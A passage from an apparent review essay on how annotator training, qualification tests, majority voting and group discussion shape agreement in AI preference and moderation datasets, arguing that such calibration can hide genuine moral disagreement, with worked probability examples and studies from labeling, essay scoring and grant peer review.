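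Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, took more care to leave some cases open. They built a content moderation benchmark from the public policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, which they broke down into 93 small rules. Annotators labeled a pilot set independently and then reviewed their disagreements with an adjudicator. The stated purpose was to settle when a rule applied and when the evidence was too thin, "not to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases". Cases with too little evidence had a separate label, "underdetermined".

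That label covers missing facts. A bloody photograph might be acceptable in a medical lesson but not in a post that celebrates violence, so annotators who don't know its purpose can leave the case open. The label would have suited the harsh letter if Ruth and Joel had disagreed only about what the mother had done, but not once they knew the facts and still disagreed about what a daughter owes her mother. Lu and colleagues also removed cases that remained ambiguous after expert review. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs reliable answers, but it would leave a reward model's training data without the cases that divided the experts.

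Hazra and colleagues found a partial alternative. Labels from different stages of their project conflicted on 57 of 1,500 items. They removed 21 because the question had missed its target, and kept the other 36 with a flag showing that more than one category could fit.

### The procedures side by side

Some recent projects calibrate people without any discussion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who are distressed or delusional. Five annotators had to open every page of the scoring guide before they could start. They then labeled several practice examples and, after each answer, saw the label the project considered correct and a written reason for it. The description of their training mentions no group meeting, so nobody had to defend a label in front of colleagues.

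| Project | Training and tests | Did labelers discuss items with each other? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Feedback on practice items, minimum agreement with researchers | Yes, in a chat room | 72% between labelers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screening test, detailed instructions | Shared chat room, mainly for questions to researchers | 73% between labelers |
| Bai and colleagues | Checks of writing, light instructions | Shared channel for pay and problems | 63% with researchers |
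| Hazra and colleagues | Worked examples, pilot round, 80% pass mark | Yes, after the pilot and over later disagreements | Kappa 0.82, 0.74 and 0.69 in three stages |
| Ariel and Laban | Ten shared answers | Yes, over gaps of two points or more | Weighted kappa 0.76 between the authors |
| Lu and colleagues | Shared pilot set | Yes, with an adjudicator after the pilot | Kappa 0.75 and 0.76 on rules and their relations |
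| Aquilina and colleagues | Practice items with correct answers | None described | Alpha 0.77 to 0.88 on safety, 0.27 to 0.49 on empathy |

The numbers in the last column can't be used to rank the procedures, because some are raw percentages while others correct for chance, and the tasks range from comparing summaries to classifying moderation rules. None of the projects measured agreement on the same items with and without calibration. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used their pilot items only for training and left them out of the agreement figures. That is sound practice for measuring reliability, but the pilot labels would have been the best available record of what labelers thought before the first discussion.

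Ariel and Laban released their annotations with the dataset, as HelpSteer2 did, so readers can check whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated on a few moral questions. A release would also need to include the pilot round's annotations to show which opinions labelers dropped during calibration.

### Factual questions and value-laden ones

The annotators in *Lost in Delusion* answered two kinds of question about the same conversations, after the same training. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for whether a chatbot had urged the user to seek professional or social support, but only 0.27 for whether it had dismissed the user's emotions. A reader can usually point to the sentence that recommends a doctor, but judging whether a reply dismisses emotions depends much more on what the reader expects from a sympathetic listener.

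These results don't show that calibration works for facts and fails for values. Aquilina and colleagues did not measure agreement before the training, so the question about support may have been easy from the start. Dismissive replies may also have been rare, and rare labels can lower alpha. Views about empathy also aren't always moral views, since two people can disagree about how warm a reply sounds but agree on how people should treat someone in distress.

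SafeTutors shows a similar but smaller difference. Agreement was highest (0.82) on whether a question was scientifically sound and lower (0.74) on whether it matched a particular risk to learning. Different people did the two tasks, so the difference between the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

Trained and untrained labelers can differ even on fairly factual material. In *REWARD-ROBUST RLHF IN LLMS*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of training with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, and could call either answer better or declare a tie. They gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5 percent. On the remaining quarter or so, one group declared a tie and the other preferred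 one answer.

With subjects like these, most of the disagreement was probably about quality, not morals. The training may have taught staff to notice small errors, but they also had more education, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of training. It does give a sense of how much disagreement to expect when hardly any values are at stake. A team that finds 70 percent agreement on moral questions shouldn't assume that the other 30 percent reflects moral conflict.

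This is harder to sort out in preference projects, which often combine several judgments in one label. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers by overall quality, which combined helpfulness, truth and harm, and only some of their prompts touched on sensitive or controversial topics. Their overall agreement of 73 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often they agreed on a case like the letter. That figure might have barely changed even if calibration had removed every moral disagreement in the data.

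### Labels from AI models

Many projects now have a language model do some or all of the labeling, a method known as AI feedback. In an early form, which Anthropic described in 2022 as Constitutional AI, a model judges how harmful answers are by a set of written principles. Researchers often justify using AI labels by showing that they agree with human ones. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for automatically generating preference data, people agreed with each other on close to 80 percent of 300 sampled comparisons. People and AI labelers agreed about as often, reaching 90 percent in one case, and AI labelers agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time. *TaP* takes this as a sign that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences.

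An AI labeler can agree with people at a high rate and still omit a minority view entirely. Suppose 80 of 100 people would always call the harsh letter harmful and 20 would always call it acceptable. Two people drawn at random give the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An AI labeler that always labels the letter harmful agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time, and two such labelers agree every time. The AI would match people more often than people match each other, but its labels would omit the view of the 20 who disagree, even without any calibration meeting or pass mark.

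AI labelers don't always agree so well. Ariel and Laban had GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 score all the answers in their benchmark for displacement. The models reached a weighted kappa of 0.61 with each other. The authors reached 0.76, but they had invented the scale, which gave them an advantage.

There is also slight evidence that a model's labels may match those of trained staff more than those of the public. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4 85 comparisons, chosen mainly because their two human groups had disagreed. It matched the trained staff on 64 percent and the outside labelers on 44 percent. Yan and colleagues compared the 64 percent with the 70 percent agreement between the human groups and concluded that AI labels were less consistent with experts. But the 85 comparisons were much harder by design, so the two figures aren't comparable.

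In other projects, AI models' labels determine which cases get close human attention. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude-4.6 label each moderation case twice. An expert adjudicated every case where any of the four labels differed, and experts audited a random 300 of the cases where all four matched. The experts based their final decisions on the policy and the evidence, and did not treat the models' answers as correct. Still, a case that would divide people could miss adjudication because the models agreed on its label.

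Written rules make this division of labor easier, since people and models can work from the same guideline. The moral decision then belongs largely to whoever wrote the rule, and a model applying it has no private judgment to hide from a senior labeler. The risk of false consensus is instead that someone later presents the labels as what people prefer. The accounts above date from 2019 to 2023, so they don't show how far OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since moved in this direction. The companies may now use human labelers for quite different work.

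People still check the AI judges in the 2026 benchmarks. Aquilina and colleagues had a language model score 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each, about 67,000 turns in all, and tested it against five human annotators' labels for 180 turns. The judge agreed well with people on safety and less well on empathy. A check like this gives a few calibrated labelers a lot of influence. If the five annotators had learned from the practice examples to give the same label to something they privately disagreed about, a judge that gave that label would have looked more accurate.

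## Guidelines, qualification tests and adjudication

Ruth and Joel can end up with matching labels without discussing them. The project can teach both of them its own answer, turn Joel away if he keeps giving a different one, or outvote him on the items where he still disagrees. Teaching might change what Joel thinks of the harsh letter, but turning him away or outvoting him changes only the dataset.

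### Rules and opinions

Whether guidelines, qualification tests and adjudication distort the data depends on what the labels are supposed to record. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should decide this before it collects any data. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software for working with text.) What they call descriptive labeling works like a very detailed survey of labelers' own judgments, while prescriptive labeling applies a single belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, and a platform enforcing its own content policy needs prescriptive ones.

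Röttger and his colleagues don't consider either approach better. Descriptive labeling may need dozens or hundreds of people per item to give representative results, and it's hard to tell a different belief from a mistake. Prescriptive labeling simplifies quality control, because any disagreement means somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. It also puts the belief in writing, where outsiders can read it and object. But somebody has to choose the belief, and no guideline covers every case, so labelers still fall back on their own views for some items. The researchers warn against leaving the choice between the two approaches open, because this produces labels that neither capture the range of opinion nor follow one rule consistently.

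They illustrated the difference with an experiment. Sixty crowd workers in the UK labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women, and gave each group different instructions.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what other people might think | 73.90% | 0.20 |
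| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; disregard your own feelings | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two labelers, is so low in two of the groups because one label was much more common than the other.

The most informative part of the design is the control group, which answered the prescriptive question with a definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. Its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with minimal instructions tend to apply their own views. If so, a project that writes a two-line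 definition and describes the resulting labels as reflecting its policy may have collected a few people's opinions instead.

The size of the effect depends on the posts used. The researchers chose only posts on which earlier labelers had split two to one. On a normal mix of posts, people would agree more even without guidelines, so guidelines would raise agreement less.

Nobody asked the prescriptive group for their personal opinions of the posts, but because people were assigned to the groups at random, those opinions were probably about as divided as the descriptive group's. The 94 percent figure therefore supports a developer's claim that its labelers applied a hate speech policy consistently, but it would be misleading as evidence that people largely agree about which posts are hateful. The 74 percent figure is a better guide to how much people agree.

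The term "preference data" can mislead readers into thinking that labelers gave their own opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that "preference" labelers often follow an external rubric. For its own dataset, 3,603 people in five countries instead compared answers according to their individual opinions.

Even as a record of a rule, labels depend on how the project phrases its question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented simple rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartments and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants saw the rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only ticked which features were present, and the researchers then worked out whether those ticks added up to a violation. (They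 call these labels "descriptive", but they mean descriptions of fact, not personal opinions.)

Twenty people judged each item under each condition. The share who found a violation differed between conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. People who ticked features usually found more violations. Telling them what the judgment was for, such as whether a meal was healthy, did not remove the difference.

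A safety project that turns its policy into a checklist could get the same result. Joel might tick "insults a private individual" for the harsh letter but say no if asked whether the letter broke the rule. Even if labelers agreed well with each other on both questions, the project would still have to decide which set of labels expressed its policy.

### What training changes

Detailed guidelines help only if people learn to apply them. Much of the research on how to train people to do this comes from other fields, particularly job appraisal and essay scoring.

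Employers often use frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn a shared standard for good and bad performance. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, found that this training makes ratings more accurate. Accuracy in this research generally means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on, so the finding shows that people can learn the experts' standard but can't show whether that standard is right.

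Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, combined data on 471 American students from four earlier studies. The students watched two videos, one of a strong manager and one of a weak manager meeting with a subordinate, and scored both managers on qualities such as leadership and interpersonal sensitivity. Before that, 302 of them had taken 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training, in which they went through the scales, scored a practice video and discussed their scores as a group. The trainer then explained why the manager in the video deserved a particular "target score". The other 169 had a general session of the same length.

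Researchers call a rater's general strictness "severity." Raters can also score particular people or qualities inconsistently, in ways that severity doesn't explain. In these data, severity accounted for almost none of the variance, with or without training (1.7 percent and 0.0 percent). Trained students varied 45 percent less than untrained students in how large a gap they saw between the two managers, and their leftover variance was 39 percent lower.

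The trained students also tended to score the weak manager lower, so they had apparently learned a standard as well as a method. Three graduate students produced the expert scores for the two videos by rating them independently and then meeting to reach a consensus. The study is limited as a model for labeling because the training included discussion, the control group had no practice video, and two managers are a narrow basis for any conclusion about severity.

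Essay scoring is a better test because its raters do differ in severity. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) had 16 raters score essays from a UCLA English placement exam before and after training. Most became more consistent, but clear differences in severity remained. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* quotes her view that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other" but can make them more self-consistent.

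*Re-training writing raters online*, by contrast, found that both online and face-to-face sessions brought raters closer together in severity. The raters had been consistent from the start, so the sessions had little room to improve consistency. Training can evidently reduce differences in severity, but not reliably.

Severity in essay scoring resembles a labeler's threshold for calling an answer harmful. If training often leaves that threshold unchanged, Joel could learn to use the scale consistently and still mark the harsh letter acceptable. But strictness about grammar is rarely a moral conviction, and people might hold moral views more firmly than marking habits, or hide them more readily.

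In *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, labelers of preference data received individual reports and took part in group debriefings before the main work. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, labelers marked the words that made a post hateful. Their agreement was between 61 and 80 percent in the early rounds, despite detailed guidelines, and rose after the team held extra guidance sessions and had them label the dataset again. The labelers may have corrected oversights or learned which words the researchers expected them to mark.

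Labelers can also pick up patterns from worked examples that the project didn't intend to teach. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions and other short texts written by crowd workers. On average, about 73 percent of the examples in the instructions shared an obvious wording pattern, and the same patterns appeared in about 61 percent of what the workers wrote. When the researchers collected new items for two of the datasets without showing examples, the patterns became much rarer.

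A labeler choosing between two answers can't copy phrases from the worked examples, as someone writing questions can. Still, if every example of a harmful letter happens to be addressed to a parent, labelers may conclude that the project gives parents special protection.

### How a pass mark removes a minority

If training doesn't change Joel's view, a test can still remove him. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), hidden test questions made up at least a fifth of what each labeler judged. Labelers got an alert whenever they failed one, which also taught them what the project expected. The researchers removed anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20 percent, and discarded all their judgments.

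The answer key can come from very few people. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labeled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, one author wrote the correct answers. Candidates had to get more than 70 percent right on sentiment and emotion. During the main work, the team told labelers about their mistakes on gold items and discarded work that scored below 70 percent.

Some qualification tests exclude no one. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes labeling the sentiment of comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Candidates needed a kappa of at least 0.65, and all 14 reached it.

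Whether a test removes a moral minority depends mainly on how many gold items are contested. Suppose a project gives candidates a pilot with 30 gold items and a pass mark of 24, the same 80 percent as in SafeTutors. Twenty items are plain, like the advice to stop taking insulin. Ten are contested, like the harsh letter, and their gold labels follow the majority view. All the candidates are equally careful and match each plain item's label with probability 0.9, since even careful people make mistakes. On each contested item, labelers who share the majority view still match with probability 0.9, but minority labelers match with probability only 0.3.

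The average scores are 27 for the majority and 20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 21 for the minority. A majority labeler passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(30−k), summed from k = 24 to 30, ≈ 0.97.

For a minority labeler, let A be the number of matches on plain items and B the number on contested ones. Even someone with a perfect 20 on the plain items needs four matches on the contested ones, so

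P(pass) = Σ P(B = b) × P(A ≥ 24 − b), summed from b = 4 to 10, ≈ 0.10.

If 1,000 people apply and 300 of them hold the minority view, about 682 applicants with the majority view and 30 with the minority view pass. The minority shrinks from 30 percent of applicants to about 4 percent of labelers.

Reducing the number of contested items makes a large difference. In the next table, the test still has 30 items and a pass mark of 24, but plain items replace contested ones.

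| Contested items in the test | Minority labelers who pass | Minority share after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 62% | 22% |
| 3 | 84% | 27% |
| 0 | 97% | 30% |

The project could also delete the ten contested items and require 16 correct answers on the remaining 20. About 96 percent of both groups would then pass, and the minority would keep its 30 percent share.

The selection also raises later agreement. Before the test, two applicants drawn at random would give the same label to a contested item about 60 percent of the time. Two labelers who passed the original test, which had ten contested items, would do so about 78 percent of the time.

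These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The example supposes that as much as a third of the test is contested and that the minority takes the same side on all ten contested items. Real dissenters may disagree with the majority about different things, so each would lose fewer points. The example also assumes that people answer sincerely. A labeler who needs the work will try to guess the expected answer, and the alerts and feedback make that easier. More dissenters would then pass, but their labels would no longer show what they think.

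The test is defensible in a prescriptive project, even with ten contested items. If Joel can set his opinion aside and apply the rule, he will match the contested gold labels as often as Ruth does and pass. If he can't, he isn't doing the job. This defense doesn't work for a project meant to find out what people prefer, because there Joel fails for giving the information the project exists to collect.

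### Careless labelers

The usual defense of tests is that they keep out people who don't read the items. This is a real problem, since people paid per label can earn more by clicking at random. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected preferences between AI answers and dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behavior. It asked people which answer they would rather receive, so even a project that wants personal opinions needs some way to detect carelessness. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes attention checks as a way to separate random noise from disagreement that may be genuine.

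But a test can catch careless people without including contested items. A labeler who chooses between two labels at random has a less than 0.1 percent chance of passing the original 30-item pilot, and only a 0.6 percent chance of passing a test with just the 20 plain items and a pass mark of 16.

A half-attentive labeler, who reads half of the items carefully and guesses on the others, is harder to catch. This labeler matches a gold label with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which gives an average score of 21 on the original test, the same as a careful minority labeler. The half-attentive labeler is more likely to pass (16 percent against 10 percent) because guessing makes the score more variable. On a test with 30 plain items, the careful minority labeler passes 97 percent of the time, while the half-attentive labeler's pass rate stays at 16 percent.

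The 20-item version would admit about 24 percent of half-attentive labelers, so replacing the contested items is better than deleting them. A project that has already run the original test could also check which items each person lost points on. On the 20 plain items, the dissenter averages 18 matches and the half-attentive labeler 14.

This solution requires the project to know in advance which items are plain, but the people who write the key may not notice that an item is contested if they all agree about it. Plain items also don't show whether a labeler understands the finer points of a guideline, which is a serious gap in prescriptive work. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) used easy items for its checks. Its teams labeled texts in several languages for inappropriate values, and every set of 50 included ten texts that an earlier screening had marked as almost certainly inappropriate.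 Native speakers had to agree with that verdict more than 95 percent of the time.

Projects can also look for carelessness without an answer key. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark on reading emotions in ambiguous situations, flagged anyone who gave the same emotion for more than 80 percent of their scenarios. The project explicitly did not treat low agreement as a sign of poor work. When all three labelers chose different emotions for a scenario, it sent the scenario to an expert. But when two agreed, their label became the gold standard, which left out the third labeler's answer even if that labeler had passed every quality check.

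### Voting and discarding

Majority voting is common on the kind of question where opinions differ most. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Of the tasks in which people rated social or subjective language on a scale, 50 percent used majority voting to settle disagreements and 25 percent kept the distribution of labels. Expert adjudication and discussion were rare.

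Most papers say too little for a reader to judge how the labelers came to agree. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found reports of training for only 18.7 percent of all tasks, and published guidelines for 34.1 percent. They caution that a project may have taken these steps without reporting them. Xu and colleagues point to a similar gap among AI developers, who largely stopped describing their labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022.

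Some projects drop divisive items. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether a chatbot knows when to apply a user's stored preferences, and it kept only cases on which all three labelers agreed. It excluded, for example, an unusual formatting style in formal writing, which some labelers found readable and others inappropriate. In the worked example, if three people from the original pool of applicants judged each item, a unanimity rule would keep about 73 percent of plain items but only about 40 percent of contested ones. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* likewise replaced texts when a third native speaker couldn't reconcile the first two labels. Discarding an item avoids recording a false verdict on it, but the finished dataset overstates how much people agreed.

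A project can also settle a disagreement and keep a record of it. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* had a senior validator decide whenever two labelers differed, and logged both original labels along with the final one. A reader can therefore check which labels the validators tended to favor.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) shows that a majority vote can hide disagreement that remains after a qualification test. The researchers ran a pilot with 20 posts and 621 participants, and selected 253 who could classify posts accurately. Three of these crowd workers then labeled each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers used the majority label and set aside 919 posts on which all three workers differed. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.46, so there was still plenty of disagreement among workers who had passed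 the test.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the individual labels and found that labelers had split two to one on 48.7 percent of the training posts. Labelers also split on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of those (42.6 percent) they disagreed over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The researchers interpreted this as a difference in where people think hate begins.

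The concentration is moderate. Three labels form three pairs, so if two-to-one splits were spread evenly, 33 percent would fall at each boundary. Posts labeled "offensive" by the majority were split most often, at 67.9 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for hate speech and 35.5 percent for normal posts. But "offensive" is the middle category, so a labeler who is slightly off in either direction will choose a neighboring label.

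Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. They trained the first on the majority labels and the second on the vote shares, so that a two-to-one split counted as two thirds and one third. The third had a separate output for each of 106 labelers and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary |
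|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Shares of the vote | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Individual labelers | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority voting presents a contested judgment as fact and that models learn this false certainty from the labels. None of their training methods closed the gap in accuracy, so they want projects to collect labels differently, for instance on a graduated scale of harm.

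The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The answer key for split posts is the majority vote of the three original labelers, and a randomly chosen one of them would match it only 67 percent of the time. A model that scores 58 percent isn't far below that. The confidence figures are more directly relevant to false consensus, but averaging 106 outputs tends to lower confidence anyway. The model trained on vote shares is a fairer comparison, and its confidence was only modestly lower.

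Muhumuza and colleagues also tried to rule out careless labeling. HateXplain includes the words that labelers highlighted to justify their labels. In 73.1 percent of pairs with different labels, the two sets of highlighted words overlapped substantially, and in some pairs they were identical. The researchers argue that these labelers had read the same content and judged it differently.

The original procedure weakens this argument. Mathew and colleagues asked people to highlight words that could justify the final label, which a majority vote had already decided, and they couldn't always get the original labelers to do it. Two people who highlighted the same slur may therefore both have been explaining the majority's label.

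Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are not enough to distinguish a labeler who applied a different threshold from one who misread the post, and that the dataset has no demographic information that might help. They tested one dataset and one kind of model. They did not test RLHF, and they only hypothesize that reward models inherit the same false certainty.

Researchers could study the outvoted labels only because Mathew and colleagues had released every labeler's choice. But the 368 people who took the pilot and did not go on to the main task never labeled the rest of the posts, so nobody can check whether the pilot turned away careless workers or people with a different idea of hate.

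## Discussion between raters who score the same items

Discussion, unlike a majority vote, can change a label before the project records it. To measure that change, researchers need each rater's judgment from before the discussion and, preferably, a second group that discussed the same items separately. Studies of labelers rarely have both, but one study of scientists judging grant applications does.

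### Four panels and one pool of applications

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They formed four panels and gave them applications from a shared pool of 25 real grant applications for cancer research. Three members of a panel read each application and scored it alone, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then met and discussed each application in the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes. After the discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores aloud, and the other members wrote down their own.

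| Krippendorff's alpha | Three reviewers, before discussion | Three reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels (average) | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Before the meetings, reviewers on the same panel agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Afterwards they agreed fairly well, but the panels agreed with one another no better than chance. A funder that ran only one panel would have seen the improvement within that panel but not the poor agreement between panels.

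One application, which the researchers called "Molloy", shows how this can happen. In each of two panels, the three assigned reviewers started with an average score of 3.0. One panel discussed the application and ended at 3.0. In the other, all three reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that "four is a very high score", meaning a very good one. After another member agreed, one reviewer changed her score to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. A third panel never discussed the application because its reviewers had given it an average of 4.3.

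The chair told the reviewers what a 4 was supposed to mean, but added no new fact about the research. Pier and colleagues call this score calibration talk, which includes any exchange in which reviewers justify a score or challenge someone else's. They counted 71 cases, lasting about 31 minutes in total. Reviewers explained their own scores in 56 of them and questioned a colleague's score in the other 15, as in the remark that gave the paper its title. Panels with more challenges also had more changes of score, with a correlation of 0.978, but four panels are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes.

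NIH deliberately lets reviewers decide what separates an "exceptional" application from an "outstanding" one, so each panel has to work out its own standard. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, suggest teaching chairs about this "local norming" so they can keep panels closer to the official scale. This training would help less where the scale doesn't define the difference between ratings.

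A labeling team could do the same with the word "harmful". If a senior labeler tells Ruth and Joel that it covers cruelty, they may both mark the harsh letter harmful. If another team's senior labeler reserves the word for danger to life or health, that team may mark the letter acceptable. Each team would report high agreement among its own labelers.

### How far the panels drifted apart

The fall in agreement between panels, from 0.231 to −0.052, is less reliable than it looks because the first figure covers all the applications and the second covers only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels started at −0.012, so it was close to chance level throughout. Agreement within panels started at −0.224 for those applications, so its improvement was even larger. But NIH procedure also encourages agreement within panels, because members who didn't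 review an application are supposed to score it within the range that the three reviewers announce, or tell the panel that they are going outside it.

Pier and colleagues also compared the panels' average scores for the 12 applications that at least two panels had discussed. The gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points on average, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In the published scores, the gap grew for seven applications, shrank for three and stayed the same for two.

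Even this comparison is flawed, because a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the starting gap leaves out the panels that had scored it badly. The four panels' starting averages for the "Albert" application ranged from 2.3 to 5.0, but the two panels that discussed it had started at 2.3 and 3.3. Comparing only panels with similar starting scores makes the gap likely to widen somewhat, whatever happens in the discussion.

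Convergence within panels can also widen the gap between panels by simple arithmetic. Suppose half of a large pool of labelers would call the harsh letter harmful, and a project draws panels of three from it. Before any discussion, the share of "harmful" labels in two such panels differs by 31 percentage points on average. If each panel then adopts its initial majority view, the average difference grows to 50 points. Two labelers from different panels still agree half the time, as before, but the panels' averages differ more because individual differences no longer cancel out within each panel.

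Pier and colleagues found that panels tended to differ more from each other on applications where their own members' scores had moved closer together. They report 20 data points for this finding, although only 12 applications had final scores from more than one panel.

An earlier Finnish study, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), had a stronger design. According to Pier and colleagues, it randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels that judged the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the reviewers' assessments more reliable. This supports the more modest conclusion that agreement within a panel doesn't have to extend to other panels, but not that discussion makes panels disagree more with each other.

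A group can still decide similar cases consistently. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021), Hu, Whiting and Bernstein brought online juries back together to decide similar cases, changing the pseudonyms so that members wouldn't realize they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority opinion.

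Suppose 70 percent of the pool would call the letter in the example harmful, and every team of three adopts the view most of its members started with. About 78 percent of teams would then unanimously call the letter harmful, and 22 percent would unanimously call it acceptable. Each team might repeat its verdict every time it met, so a project with only one team couldn't tell from that consistency whether the team's verdict matched the majority view in the pool.

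Grant reviewers judging scientific merit may readily defer to a colleague who knows a method better, but labelers may be less willing to defer on a moral question such as what a daughter owes her mother. The three psychiatrists who rated AI answers about mental health still disagreed widely after 90 minutes of training and discussion. The NIH-style panels were also simulations with no funding at stake, though most participants rated them as very similar or identical to real meetings.

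### Seeing other people's scores

Reviewers sometimes change their scores without hearing any argument. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* (2019) describes an experiment in which Harvard researchers had 277 academics from US medical schools score funding applications. The researchers then showed reviewers invented scores, which they attributed to other experts and set at random above or below each reviewer's own. Of the reviewers who saw these scores, 47.1 percent changed their own, and all but one of those moved toward the invented scores. Nobody changed their score in a control group that had the same opportunity but saw no other scores.

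The experiment was anonymous, so reviewers had little reason to fear a colleague's disapproval. Many may have believed that the other experts had noticed something they had missed. Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, said that taking other experts' opinions into account is generally good. But the invented scores contained no information about the application, so any agreement they produced was misleading, even if the reviewers were sincere. Highly cited academics changed their scores less often than others, and women changed theirs more often than men. If labelers differ in the same way, the final label will depend partly on who is most willing to change their score.

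General feedback about a reviewer's scoring habits seems to have less effect. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly assigned 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation to receive one of two reports. One compared the reviewer's scores with the committee's. The other gave only general information, including the spread of the committee's scores. Over the following year, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points on a ten-point scale in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the second. The difference between the two groups was not significant.

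The personal reports didn't tell reviewers how to interpret the criteria or which scores to change. The general report may also have influenced people, and the researchers couldn't rule that out because every group received a report. Still, the two experiments suggest that telling Joel he marks fewer answers harmful than his colleagues do might have little effect, while showing him their label for the harsh letter might lead him to change his own.

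### Arguments about facts and sarcasm

Discussion between labelers has produced its best results on questions with a right answer. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired online workers who had given different answers and let them argue in a chat window. One task was to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules for this were not obvious. For example, workers could assume that a national official lived in her country, but not that a city official lived in her city.

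Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with only 6.8 points when workers read one prewritten argument for the other answer and then reconsidered. On a word puzzle with many possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 percent, though only 12 workers took part.

The researchers read the conversations to learn why workers had changed their answers about where people lived. They attributed 79 percent of the changes to a convincing argument, 18 percent to a better understanding of the rules and 3 percent to agreement on the meaning of something in the question. Workers then answered four new questions alone. Those who had discussed earlier questions got 73.9 percent right, compared with 66.7 percent for workers who had neither discussed questions nor read counterarguments, but the difference was not significant. The conversations corrected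 the answers that workers discussed, but there is little evidence that they improved later work.

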